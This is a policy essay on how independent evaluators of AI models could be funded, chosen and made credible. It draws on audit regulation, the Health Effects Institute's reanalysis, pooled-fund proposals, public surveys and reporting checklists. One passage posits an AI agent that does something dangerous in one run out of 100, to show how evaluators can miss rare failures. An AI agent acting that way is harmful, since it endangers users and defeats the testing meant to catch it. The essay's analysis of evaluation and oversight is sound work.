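The United States changed its rules for company audits after the energy company Enron collapsed. Tech Policy Press recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Under the act and later amendments, listed companies and broker-dealers must pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work. Companies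 that don't pay face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, oversees the board.

The PCAOB's fee pays for inspectors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor, who can lose a client by being strict. Inspections give auditors a reason to be careful, but Kalkar and colleagues cite no evidence that audits improved. In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, professional auditors were more willing to approve a company's accounts when they merely imagined that it had hired them. The PCAOB therefore mostly shows that a law can make a whole industry pay for oversight.

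When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is worried about a particular firm, it can order a review by an independent expert, called a "skilled person", and the firm has to pay. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert. A firm that makes the appointment can still look for someone sympathetic, but it can't use its payment to influence the choice when the FCA appoints. Kalkar and colleagues give no results for these reviews either, so the case for them rests on their design.

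A power like the FCA's would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face in July, because a regulator could have chosen the investigators and set their terms itself, and sent OpenAI the bill. However, regulators need a reason to order such a review, so it suits known incidents better than routine checks before a release.

### How the Health Effects Institute rechecked a disputed study

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry, whose interests conflict, launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to produce research on air pollution that both could trust. Each typically supplies about half of HEI's budget. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board, which appoints the scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. One committee chooses research teams by competition and a separate one reviews their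 results. HEI publishes all results, including those its sponsors dislike.

A dispute in 1997 tested this arrangement. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. An American Cancer Society study of more than 550,000 adults found a difference of 17%. The EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles in the air. Critics in industry and Congress wanted outsiders to check the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. In April 1997 Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered full access to its data. The American Cancer Society later did the same.

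According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the reanalysis and excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies. When candidates had spoken publicly about the new limits, the board considered what they had said and in what tone, rather than rejecting them automatically.

Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the reanalysis. The nine experts first assessed the teams' competence, then checked for conflicts of interest, such as advocacy on the limits or close collaboration with the original researchers. They recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The original researchers supplied data, answered questions and could publish comments, but they did not take part in the reanalysis.

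Krewski's team audited a sample of the data and repeated the original calculations. They found a few coding errors, which made no material difference. The relative risk of death was 1.28 in the Six Cities Study, compared with 1.26 originally, and 1.18 in the Cancer Society study, compared with 1.17. The link between fine particles and deaths also appeared in the other statistical models the team tried, but it was weaker in those that accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities or for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. A separate panel reviewed the work and warned that no single study could establish that pollution caused the deaths.

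This is good evidence that the design can work. Vehicle makers had reason to hope the original finding would fail, and the EPA, which had already relied on it, had reason to hope it would hold up. HEI published results unwelcome to each of them. But this is only one case, and some of the praise for the model comes from HEI itself. In *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, Greenbaum (2012), who was HEI's president, told a congressional committee that joint and balanced funding had produced trusted science for over 30 years.

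The political argument continued after the reanalysis. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how Congress and the EPA challenged the study as "secret science" because the participants' health data stayed confidential. If a developer redacts an AI evaluator's evidence, the evaluator should expect similar objections, however carefully it was chosen.

The balance between HEI's sponsors would be hard to reproduce in AI. If only developers pay into a fund, every contributor may gain from lenient verdicts. The fund would need money, or at least board members, from groups that lose when a dangerous model reaches the market, such as insurers.

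### Proposals for pooled funds

In 2025 Tech Policy Press published a plan for leading AI companies to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Each of the largest companies would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect an opt-in fee from the industry and assign auditors to audits. In November, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a law that would make companies pay. Under their plan, an oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it.

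| Arrangement | Who pays | Is payment compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Policy Press fund | AI companies, perhaps with donors | No | The fund |
| Federation of American Scientists clearinghouse | AI companies | No | The clearinghouse |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | AI companies | Yes | The fund's administrator, with an allocation committee |
| Philanthropic funding | Donors | No | The developer and evaluator, by agreement |

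A voluntary fund leaves developers with much of their present power. A company could refuse to join, or withdraw its money after a harsh verdict, and that threat could influence the fund's managers when they choose the next evaluator. A trust can reduce the risk by collecting the money in advance. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

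Since 1992, US law has required drug companies to pay fees that help fund the FDA's review of their trials, and the agency decides whether each drug is safe enough to sell. A compulsory fund for AI evaluation would also depend on the industry as a whole, but no single company could threaten to stop paying.

### From one company's fee to a published report

Suppose a developer spends $40 billion on AI infrastructure in a year. Kalkar and colleagues would base its fee on the expected workload and don't give a figure, but the 0.05% formula would make it $20 million. The developer plans to release a model, and the question is whether that model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Under their proposal, the money and the work would proceed as follows:

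1. The developer pays the fee in advance. The administrator combines it with other companies' fees, so the money has no link to a particular evaluator. A publicly accountable body approves the fund's budget, and independent auditors check its accounts every year.
2. The administrator divides the pool among evaluations, a protected reserve for retests and incidents, grants for new methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and running costs.
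3. Evaluators qualified in biological risk bid for the work. Each submits a plan that names the model version, the methods and the evidence it needs. An allocation committee checks expertise and security before it compares prices. The developer can object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
4. The evaluator starts testing. If the developer refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If the evidence still doesn't arrive, the evaluator can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the developer can't get a pass by withholding information.
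5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator has collected the data and when it submits the final assessment. Evaluators earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
6. The developer responds to the findings and fixes problems, and the evaluator retests the model. If they disagree about a finding, evaluators who had no part in the original work review it, and the reserve pays them.
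7. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report. The public gets a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations.

Steps 3 and 4 would change the most for today's evaluators, because the developer could not choose the evaluator or decide alone what the evaluator sees. Step 7 is disappointing because the proposed statement need only give the result and its limits, while METR told the public in its autumn reviews why it doubted Anthropic's evidence. A compulsory scheme should publish at least as much reasoning as METR already does under voluntary agreements.

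The administrator would also sit inside the oversight body, which licenses the evaluators and judges their work. Separate governance should help, but a separate organisation would be safer, because an evaluator that upset the head of the oversight body could otherwise fear losing both its licence and its next contract. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for Humane Intelligence, a company that could plausibly seek contracts under such a scheme. That is a reason to have people outside the evaluation business work out the details.

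### Philanthropic money

METR relies on philanthropic funding. An evaluator funded this way does not have to take money from the companies it judges or wait for a legislature to create a fund. Donors can also pay for work that no company or regulator has requested, such as a new method for detecting deception.

However, donations don't change who chooses the evaluator. In this respect a company-funded scheme with compulsory assignment could be more independent than a charity.

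Evaluators can also come to depend on their donors. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the amount of work needed. The source of the money can also make people distrust an evaluator's results. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its priorities. Such attacks aren't evidence of biased results, but an evaluator that depends on donations from one movement will struggle to persuade people who distrust that movement, and its donors may stop giving if its results suggest that their concerns are exaggerated.

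It would be sensible to pay for legally required evaluations with compulsory fees, and for research and investigations that nobody has ordered with donations. Evaluators funded by donations could then also check the work of those paid from fees, and the two groups would have different reasons to please their funders.

### Objections to central funding and assignment

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, since 0.05% of capital spending is one dollar in every 2,000, but it is more serious for small ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that smaller firms may be unable to take part if assurance is too expensive. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so this warning goes against a seller's usual interest. Kalkar and colleagues would charge on a sliding scale and require independent evaluation only for sufficiently risky uses, which answers most of the objection.

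Delay is harder to solve. HEI took seven months to choose Krewski's team and another four to settle the terms of access to the data. It published the results 39 months after Harvard's request. At the average pace that Kalkar and colleagues cite for leading labs, one model every two months, a developer would release about 20 models in that time. HEI was also slow in its early years. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that HEI had completed four of 49 projects.

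Much of the delay came from arrangements that an AI fund could make in advance. It could approve evaluators, check their security and agree standard confidentiality terms before any model was ready. Evaluators could also bid for a year's work on one type of risk instead of bidding for each model. Appeals and retests would still take time, so the law would have to specify whether a developer may release the model while they continue. Allowing release would give the developer a reason to prolong a dispute, but forbidding it could let a slow or hostile evaluator hold up a safe product.

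Central assignment can also send the wrong specialist. The Gujarat experiment could assign auditors at random because they all measured similar pollutants, but an expert on cyberattacks may know little about viruses. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore license evaluators for particular kinds of work and match them to the task. Matching makes the choice more predictable when few evaluators are qualified. If only two organisations can assess biological risk and the fund alternates between them, a developer will get the same one every second time and has reason to seek favour with both. Rotation also loses some of what evaluators learn about a company's systems on earlier visits. Grants for new evaluators would ease both problems, but only after several years.

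The most serious objection is that a government could use the fund to control the verdicts. It could steer work towards evaluators who shared its views, without having to edit any reports. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and left them more open to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse it proposes would also be a federal body, exposed to the same influence.

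Secrecy would make such control hard to detect. In August the Cato Institute (2026) criticised a federal framework for testing frontier models because the government would not disclose the criteria, the companies covered or the "trusted partners" with early access. Outsiders could not check whether the evaluators were competent, let alone whether officials had favoured their allies.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could sit outside government, which might protect it from political shifts and budget cuts. Somebody would still have to appoint its leaders. It could follow HEI, where sponsors with opposing interests must agree on the board but then have no say over the committees that assign the work. An AI fund could add a fee formula written into law, so that a minister couldn't cut its income after an unwelcome verdict. It could also publish every assignment with the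 reasons and the names of the unsuccessful bidders, so that outsiders could see whether the same evaluators kept winning after a change of government.

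## What makes a verdict credible to regulators and the public

People may not believe a verdict even when a fund chooses the evaluator fairly and publishes its reasons. A verdict is reliable if its methods usually give the right answer, and credible if the people who have to act on it believe it. Investors believed the AAA ratings on risky mortgages until the housing market collapsed. Politicians attacked the Harvard Six Cities study as "secret science" even after Krewski's team had carefully confirmed its findings.

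Ideally, people would trust verdicts in proportion to how reliable they are. Anything that raises trust in every verdict, sound or not, would make the public easier to mislead.

### What surveys of the public found

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of US adults released on 30 September, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the same survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

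Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a similar result from a July survey of 1,690 respondents, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Eighty-nine percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Forty-three percent thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

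Two pollsters asked different questions and got nearly the same answer, so the support is probably real. But neither pollster named an evaluator. Someone can want independent standards and still distrust METR, a government institute and every commercial assessor, and then no verdict will reassure them.

The more detailed surveys on who should oversee AI come from advocacy organisations. Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that adults ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations as the best bodies to determine how advanced AI develops, with AI companies fourth. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and it asked who should decide how AI develops, not who should test it.

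Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of licensed verifiers and 17% a negative one. Fathom promotes these organisations and calls them a key part of its work. Kalkar and colleagues, citing the same research, report that 56% would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop safeguards. Few respondents can have known much about licensed verifiers beforehand, so their answers probably depended heavily on the description they were given. Fathom usually describes verifiers as "independent" and "expert-led", and critics dispute both descriptions.

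Fathom's framework is also voluntary for AI companies, while Quinnipiac asked about a requirement. Politicians who cite the 86% to argue for a voluntary scheme are therefore citing support for something stricter.

In a study for a commission of Virginia's legislature, Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) examined what makes verification credible. The law that ordered the study (Virginia's Legislative Information System) also requires the commission to consider whether licensing would be feasible, if it recommends a verification scheme. According to Kalkar and colleagues, survey participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition. Participants found verifiers useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight was too weak, and rated a mix of verifiers and other safeguards at least as highly as verifiers alone.

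The study came from a university centre whose first director, according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)*, is Gabriella Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors. The two works are therefore not independent support for the idea. Still, the emphasis on expertise should caution anyone writing conflict-of-interest rules. If people care most about competence, a panel that excludes every specialist with industry ties could lose as much credibility as it gains.

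### Whether disclosing a conflict lowers trust

Unlike surveys, which record what people say they value, experiments can test what changes their minds about a particular result. In an experiment published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health, or nobody as the funder.

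Naming a company as the trial's funder cut the odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug by about a third compared with naming no funder (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94). It cut the odds by about half compared with naming a government funder (0.52, 0.37 to 0.71). At that ratio, if 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would after the same trial with company funding.

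The doctors marked down high-quality company-funded trials about as much as poor ones, even though a rigorous design leaves a funder less room to influence the result. But moving from a medium-quality trial to a high-quality one tripled the odds of prescribing (odds ratio 3.07), which more than made up for company funding. This suggests that rigorous methods may help offset an evaluator's unavoidable tie, provided that readers are able to judge those methods.

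Other experiments found much weaker effects. A trial with 354 French general practitioners, published in 2018, found no evidence that reporting funding or conflicts greatly changed their confidence in a study's conclusions. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) gave peer reviewers at a medical journal the authors' conflict disclosures either before or after they judged a manuscript. Manuscripts scored an average of 2.74 out of 5 when reviewers had the disclosures beforehand and 2.70 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

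Disclosing a conflict of interest can raise trust. Sunita Sah and colleagues found in 2018 that blog readers who didn't think hard about such a disclosure took it as a sign of the writer's expertise. In earlier experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt.

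The same kind of disclosure can halve the odds that readers act on a finding, have no effect, or make the finding more persuasive, depending on the audience. Evaluators can't assume that readers will discount a finding by the right amount, but they can help by stating how large a tie is and what power it gave the developer. Readers learn very little from "OpenAI provided computing credits" unless they also know the value of the credits, whether OpenAI could withdraw them, and whether it could change the text.

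A consortium that admits developers should expect to lose some public trust, even if the developers behave perfectly. John Besley and colleagues reported in 2017 that people saw a health research partnership as less legitimate when it included an industry partner. Developers may also improve the tests, so this finding doesn't settle whether they should be members.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and split votes

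Evaluators who worry that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore them may lose little trust if they state it as a numerical range. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond to uncertainty in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of which ran on the BBC News website. Some people read only a figure, such as the number of people out of work. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. The range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while the vague sentence reduced it more.

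This supports publishing intervals, such as METR's 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiments used far narrower ranges than METR's other interval, 13 to 11,400 hours, so how readers would respond to that one is less clear.

Disagreement among experts seems to hurt credibility more than a margin of error does. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while signs that experts disagreed usually had negative ones.

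Research on courts addresses split votes more directly. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott (2009) found that people were more willing to accept a US Supreme Court decision when the justices were unanimous, including people who disliked the outcome. But Michael Salamone (2014) found that on issues people cared about, a dissent could make the losing side more willing to accept the decision, apparently because it showed that someone had argued their case.

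Many people care about AI safety, so Salamone's result may be the better guide, but nobody should rely on it heavily. Dissent is a familiar part of a court's work, but a reader who learns that two out of nine evaluators thought a model could help build a weapon may simply conclude that the model is dangerous.

That reader might be right. The earlier arithmetic on shared errors showed that a lone dissent can make the majority's verdict stronger evidence, but few readers will work that out on their own. A panel can help them by stating what all its members accept, where they disagree and what evidence would lead them to agree. The dissenters on blood pressure did much of this when they named the patients they were worried about.

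Honesty can also reduce support for a verdict while raising trust in the body that issued it. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. A frank account of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. An evaluator that expects to issue many verdicts should accept less support for one in exchange for more trust, because that trust will affect how people receive the next.

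### What a regulator needs before it can rely on outsiders

Regulators have to defend their decisions. If an agency blocks a model, the developer may sue, and if the agency allows a dangerous one, the public will ask what the agency knew. The FDA can follow its advisory committees with some confidence because its own staff have studied the same trials. An AI regulator may have only the evaluator's report, so it needs other reasons to rely on that report.

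**Accreditation** gives regulators and the public some assurance that an evaluator is competent. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assessment firm BABL AI, says accreditation is the infrastructure to build first because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another assessment firm, wants an accreditor to oversee assessors because customers pay them and will always suspect them of partiality. Both men sell assessments and might gain from a system that shuts out weaker competitors, but the problem they describe is real.

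Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with simulated cases hidden in their routine work, so that they can't make a special effort for the test. There are no agreed criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators yet, so Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an accreditor can check today, such as technical knowledge and written procedures.

A competent evaluation doesn't help a regulator who misunderstands what the evaluator examined. Sullivan complains that "AI audit" can mean a review of a company's management or a search for bias in its product, which are different jobs. A usable verdict specifies the version of the model, the permitted uses, the safeguards in place and whatever the evaluator left out. The permitted uses matter because the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and a favourable finding about its email drafting doesn't show that it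 is safe for screening applicants.

The full record behind a verdict matters because a summary can hide weak evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for its automated system's data. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply complete and credible information on time, which hampered later audits. A regulator should find out who holds the evidence before relying on a verdict.

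Under the proposal, the body that licenses evaluators would get the complete report, but a regulator or court would get it only when the company had to fix something. This is a gap, because a regulator about to rely on a favourable verdict needs the record just as much. False passes are the errors that put people in danger, and since they require no fixes, they would not trigger disclosure of the full report.

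Repeating an evaluation is harder for AI than for most products because a model can respond differently each time. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous in one run out of every 100. An evaluator who watches 50 runs has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If two evaluators each watch 50 runs, only one of them will see the behaviour almost half the time, even if both did the same work competently. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of runs and the range of failure rates consistent with the results, and should not treat a clean result as refuting another evaluator's finding of dangerous behaviour.

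Brown says agents are the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many situations. Evaluators often have to test an agent's parts separately and then judge whether the whole is probably safe. They can at least write down their plan before they start, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, and report separately on anything they decided to explore along the way. Otherwise a regulator can't tell a prediction that held up in testing from a pattern someone noticed afterwards.

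**A route of appeal** lets people correct mistakes without a lawsuit. Kalkar and colleagues propose one for developers, but developers will never appeal against a favourable result, so appeals alone would correct false alarms but not false passes. Their proposal partly addresses this by having the licensing body inspect a random sample of evaluations, those with the highest stakes and those that draw credible complaints. The body could accept the work, require corrections or find it materially deficient. Users, rival researchers and the evaluator's own dissenting staff should be able to trigger such a review.

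It is still unclear who would pay if a model passed an evaluation and then caused harm. Brown wants specialised insurance for assessors. Insurers would then have their own reason to check assessors' methods, though they would struggle to price the insurance with so few past claims.

### The National Guideline Clearinghouse

From 1998 to 2018, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality ran the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free website where doctors, hospitals and insurers could look up and compare medical guidelines. The site listed only guidelines that came from an organisation such as a medical society or government agency, drew on a documented search of the evidence, and were no more than five years old.

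Many weak guidelines met these criteria. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine urged the Clearinghouse to remove those whose trustworthiness nobody could determine. From June 2014 the Clearinghouse also required guidelines to have a systematic review and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the recommended care and its alternatives. The agency later began to publish ratings of how closely individual guidelines followed the Institute's standards, which gave readers more information than a pass.

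The Clearinghouse filtered guidelines by how their panels had worked, not by whether their advice was right. In early 2016, for example, it dropped IDSA's 2006 Lyme disease guideline as out of date, even though a second panel had upheld all its recommendations. It kept a rival society's newer guideline, which favoured longer antibiotic treatment that most infectious disease specialists rejected. Supporters of the rival guideline could then point to its listing on a government website.

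The Clearinghouse had applied its rules correctly. An insurer would still have been wrong to treat a listing as an endorsement, and a regulator would be wrong to treat an AI evaluator's accreditation as proof that a particular verdict is right. A register can save regulators from reading reports that don't meet minimum standards, but they still have to read the ones that do.

An AI register would work better if findings lapsed when their stated conditions changed, as Brundage and colleagues want, than if they lapsed after five years. The register should also show conflicting verdicts on the same model side by side, as the Clearinghouse did for guidelines.

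The website closed in July 2018 when its federal funding ran out, although it cost only about $1.2 million a year. ECRI, the nonprofit contractor that ran it, opened a replacement a few months later. Regulators and hospitals that build their procedures around a free public filter need to know who will pay for it in ten years.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Nobody can sort good reports from bad ones if the reports leave out basic facts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team included people from METR and SecureBio and consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies. The checklist covers six subjects: the threat, the test and its scoring, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with humans or another baseline, and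 the interpretation of the results.

Some of its questions would expose problems that a score conceals:

- Which results would show that the model has a dangerous ability, and which would rule it out?
- Which safeguards were active during the test?
- How many times did the evaluators run it, and how uncertain is the result?
- How long did people have to interpret the results before the model's release?
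- Were there notable disagreements about what the results meant?

The last question brings dissent into the report without requiring a formal vote, though not in the dissenters' own words. The question about time is especially useful because a company that had two days to interpret an alarming result before a scheduled launch was under obvious pressure to explain it away.

As McCaslin and colleagues make clear, STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A thorough description of a bad test could score full marks. CONSORT, medicine's checklist for reporting clinical trials, has similar limits. A 2012 Cochrane review found that trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT tended to be reported more completely, but many reports still left out important details.

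*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), covers every type of evaluation but is less detailed than STREAM. The ministry asks evaluators to explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, and the limits of the results. It also asks them to disclose their relationship with the developer, which isn't in STREAM's summary checklist. A regulator would do well to require the disclosures in both documents.

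The Canadian advice uses a simple example to show why a score without a margin of error misleads. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may be no better. A regulator that set the minimum safety score at 85 would pass one and fail the other largely by chance.

Both documents would give some readers more sensitive detail than others. The Canadian institute would keep dangerous question sets, attack methods and part of each test out of public reports, but share more detail with trusted bodies under controls. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The public then has to trust the third party as well, but this is better than trusting the developer alone.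 The third party should specify what it read and whether that material supports the conclusion, because it could truthfully write "we have reviewed the material" even if it found the material unconvincing.

### The dispute over evaluators' affiliations

In September 2026, an argument broke out over which evaluators the US government and AI companies should trust. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also faulted individuals, including some at METR, for ties to the effective altruism movement.

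One tie was the marriage between a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another was an Anthropic employee's recent move to METR. METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to judging models.

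METR's answer is sound but incomplete. The dates matter because an investigator can't be swayed by a board seat that the spouse doesn't yet have, although talks about a seat could have begun earlier. The complaint is also about more than money. Marriage to a director of the foundation plainly counts as a conflict under METR's own reasonable-outsider test. The investigator should stay out of METR's work on OpenAI while Christiano remains on the board. That would take one person off METR's work on one company's models and remove an easy reason to dismiss its findings.

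The charge about effective altruism is harder to answer because it concerns beliefs. Membership of the movement is not enough to discredit a finding. A more serious objection, which would apply to any movement, is that evaluators and company staff think too much alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that the two groups share "similar schools of thought" about AI risk and could become an ideological "monoculture".

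The alternatives that came up that month have ties of their own. Booz Allen, a government contractor that evaluates AI for clients, has no obvious link to effective altruism, but it depends on those clients for business. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. These developers have the expertise, but NICE would exclude a rival's employee from the discussion. One former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack, but his reputation can't substitute for a staff and a method.

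Everyone qualified to evaluate models has ties or opinions, so an evaluator can't answer a charge of bias by claiming to have none. Kalkar and colleagues set a more realistic standard, which lets evaluators hold strong views as long as those views don't settle the finding in advance. Outsiders can check this if the evaluator states before testing what result would change its mind, as STREAM recommends, and then keeps to it. An evaluator known for fearing catastrophe becomes more believable when it reports that a model fell short of a danger threshold. METR reported this about GPT-5.6 Sol, although critics who suspect METR of favouring the companies can read the same verdict as proof that it does.
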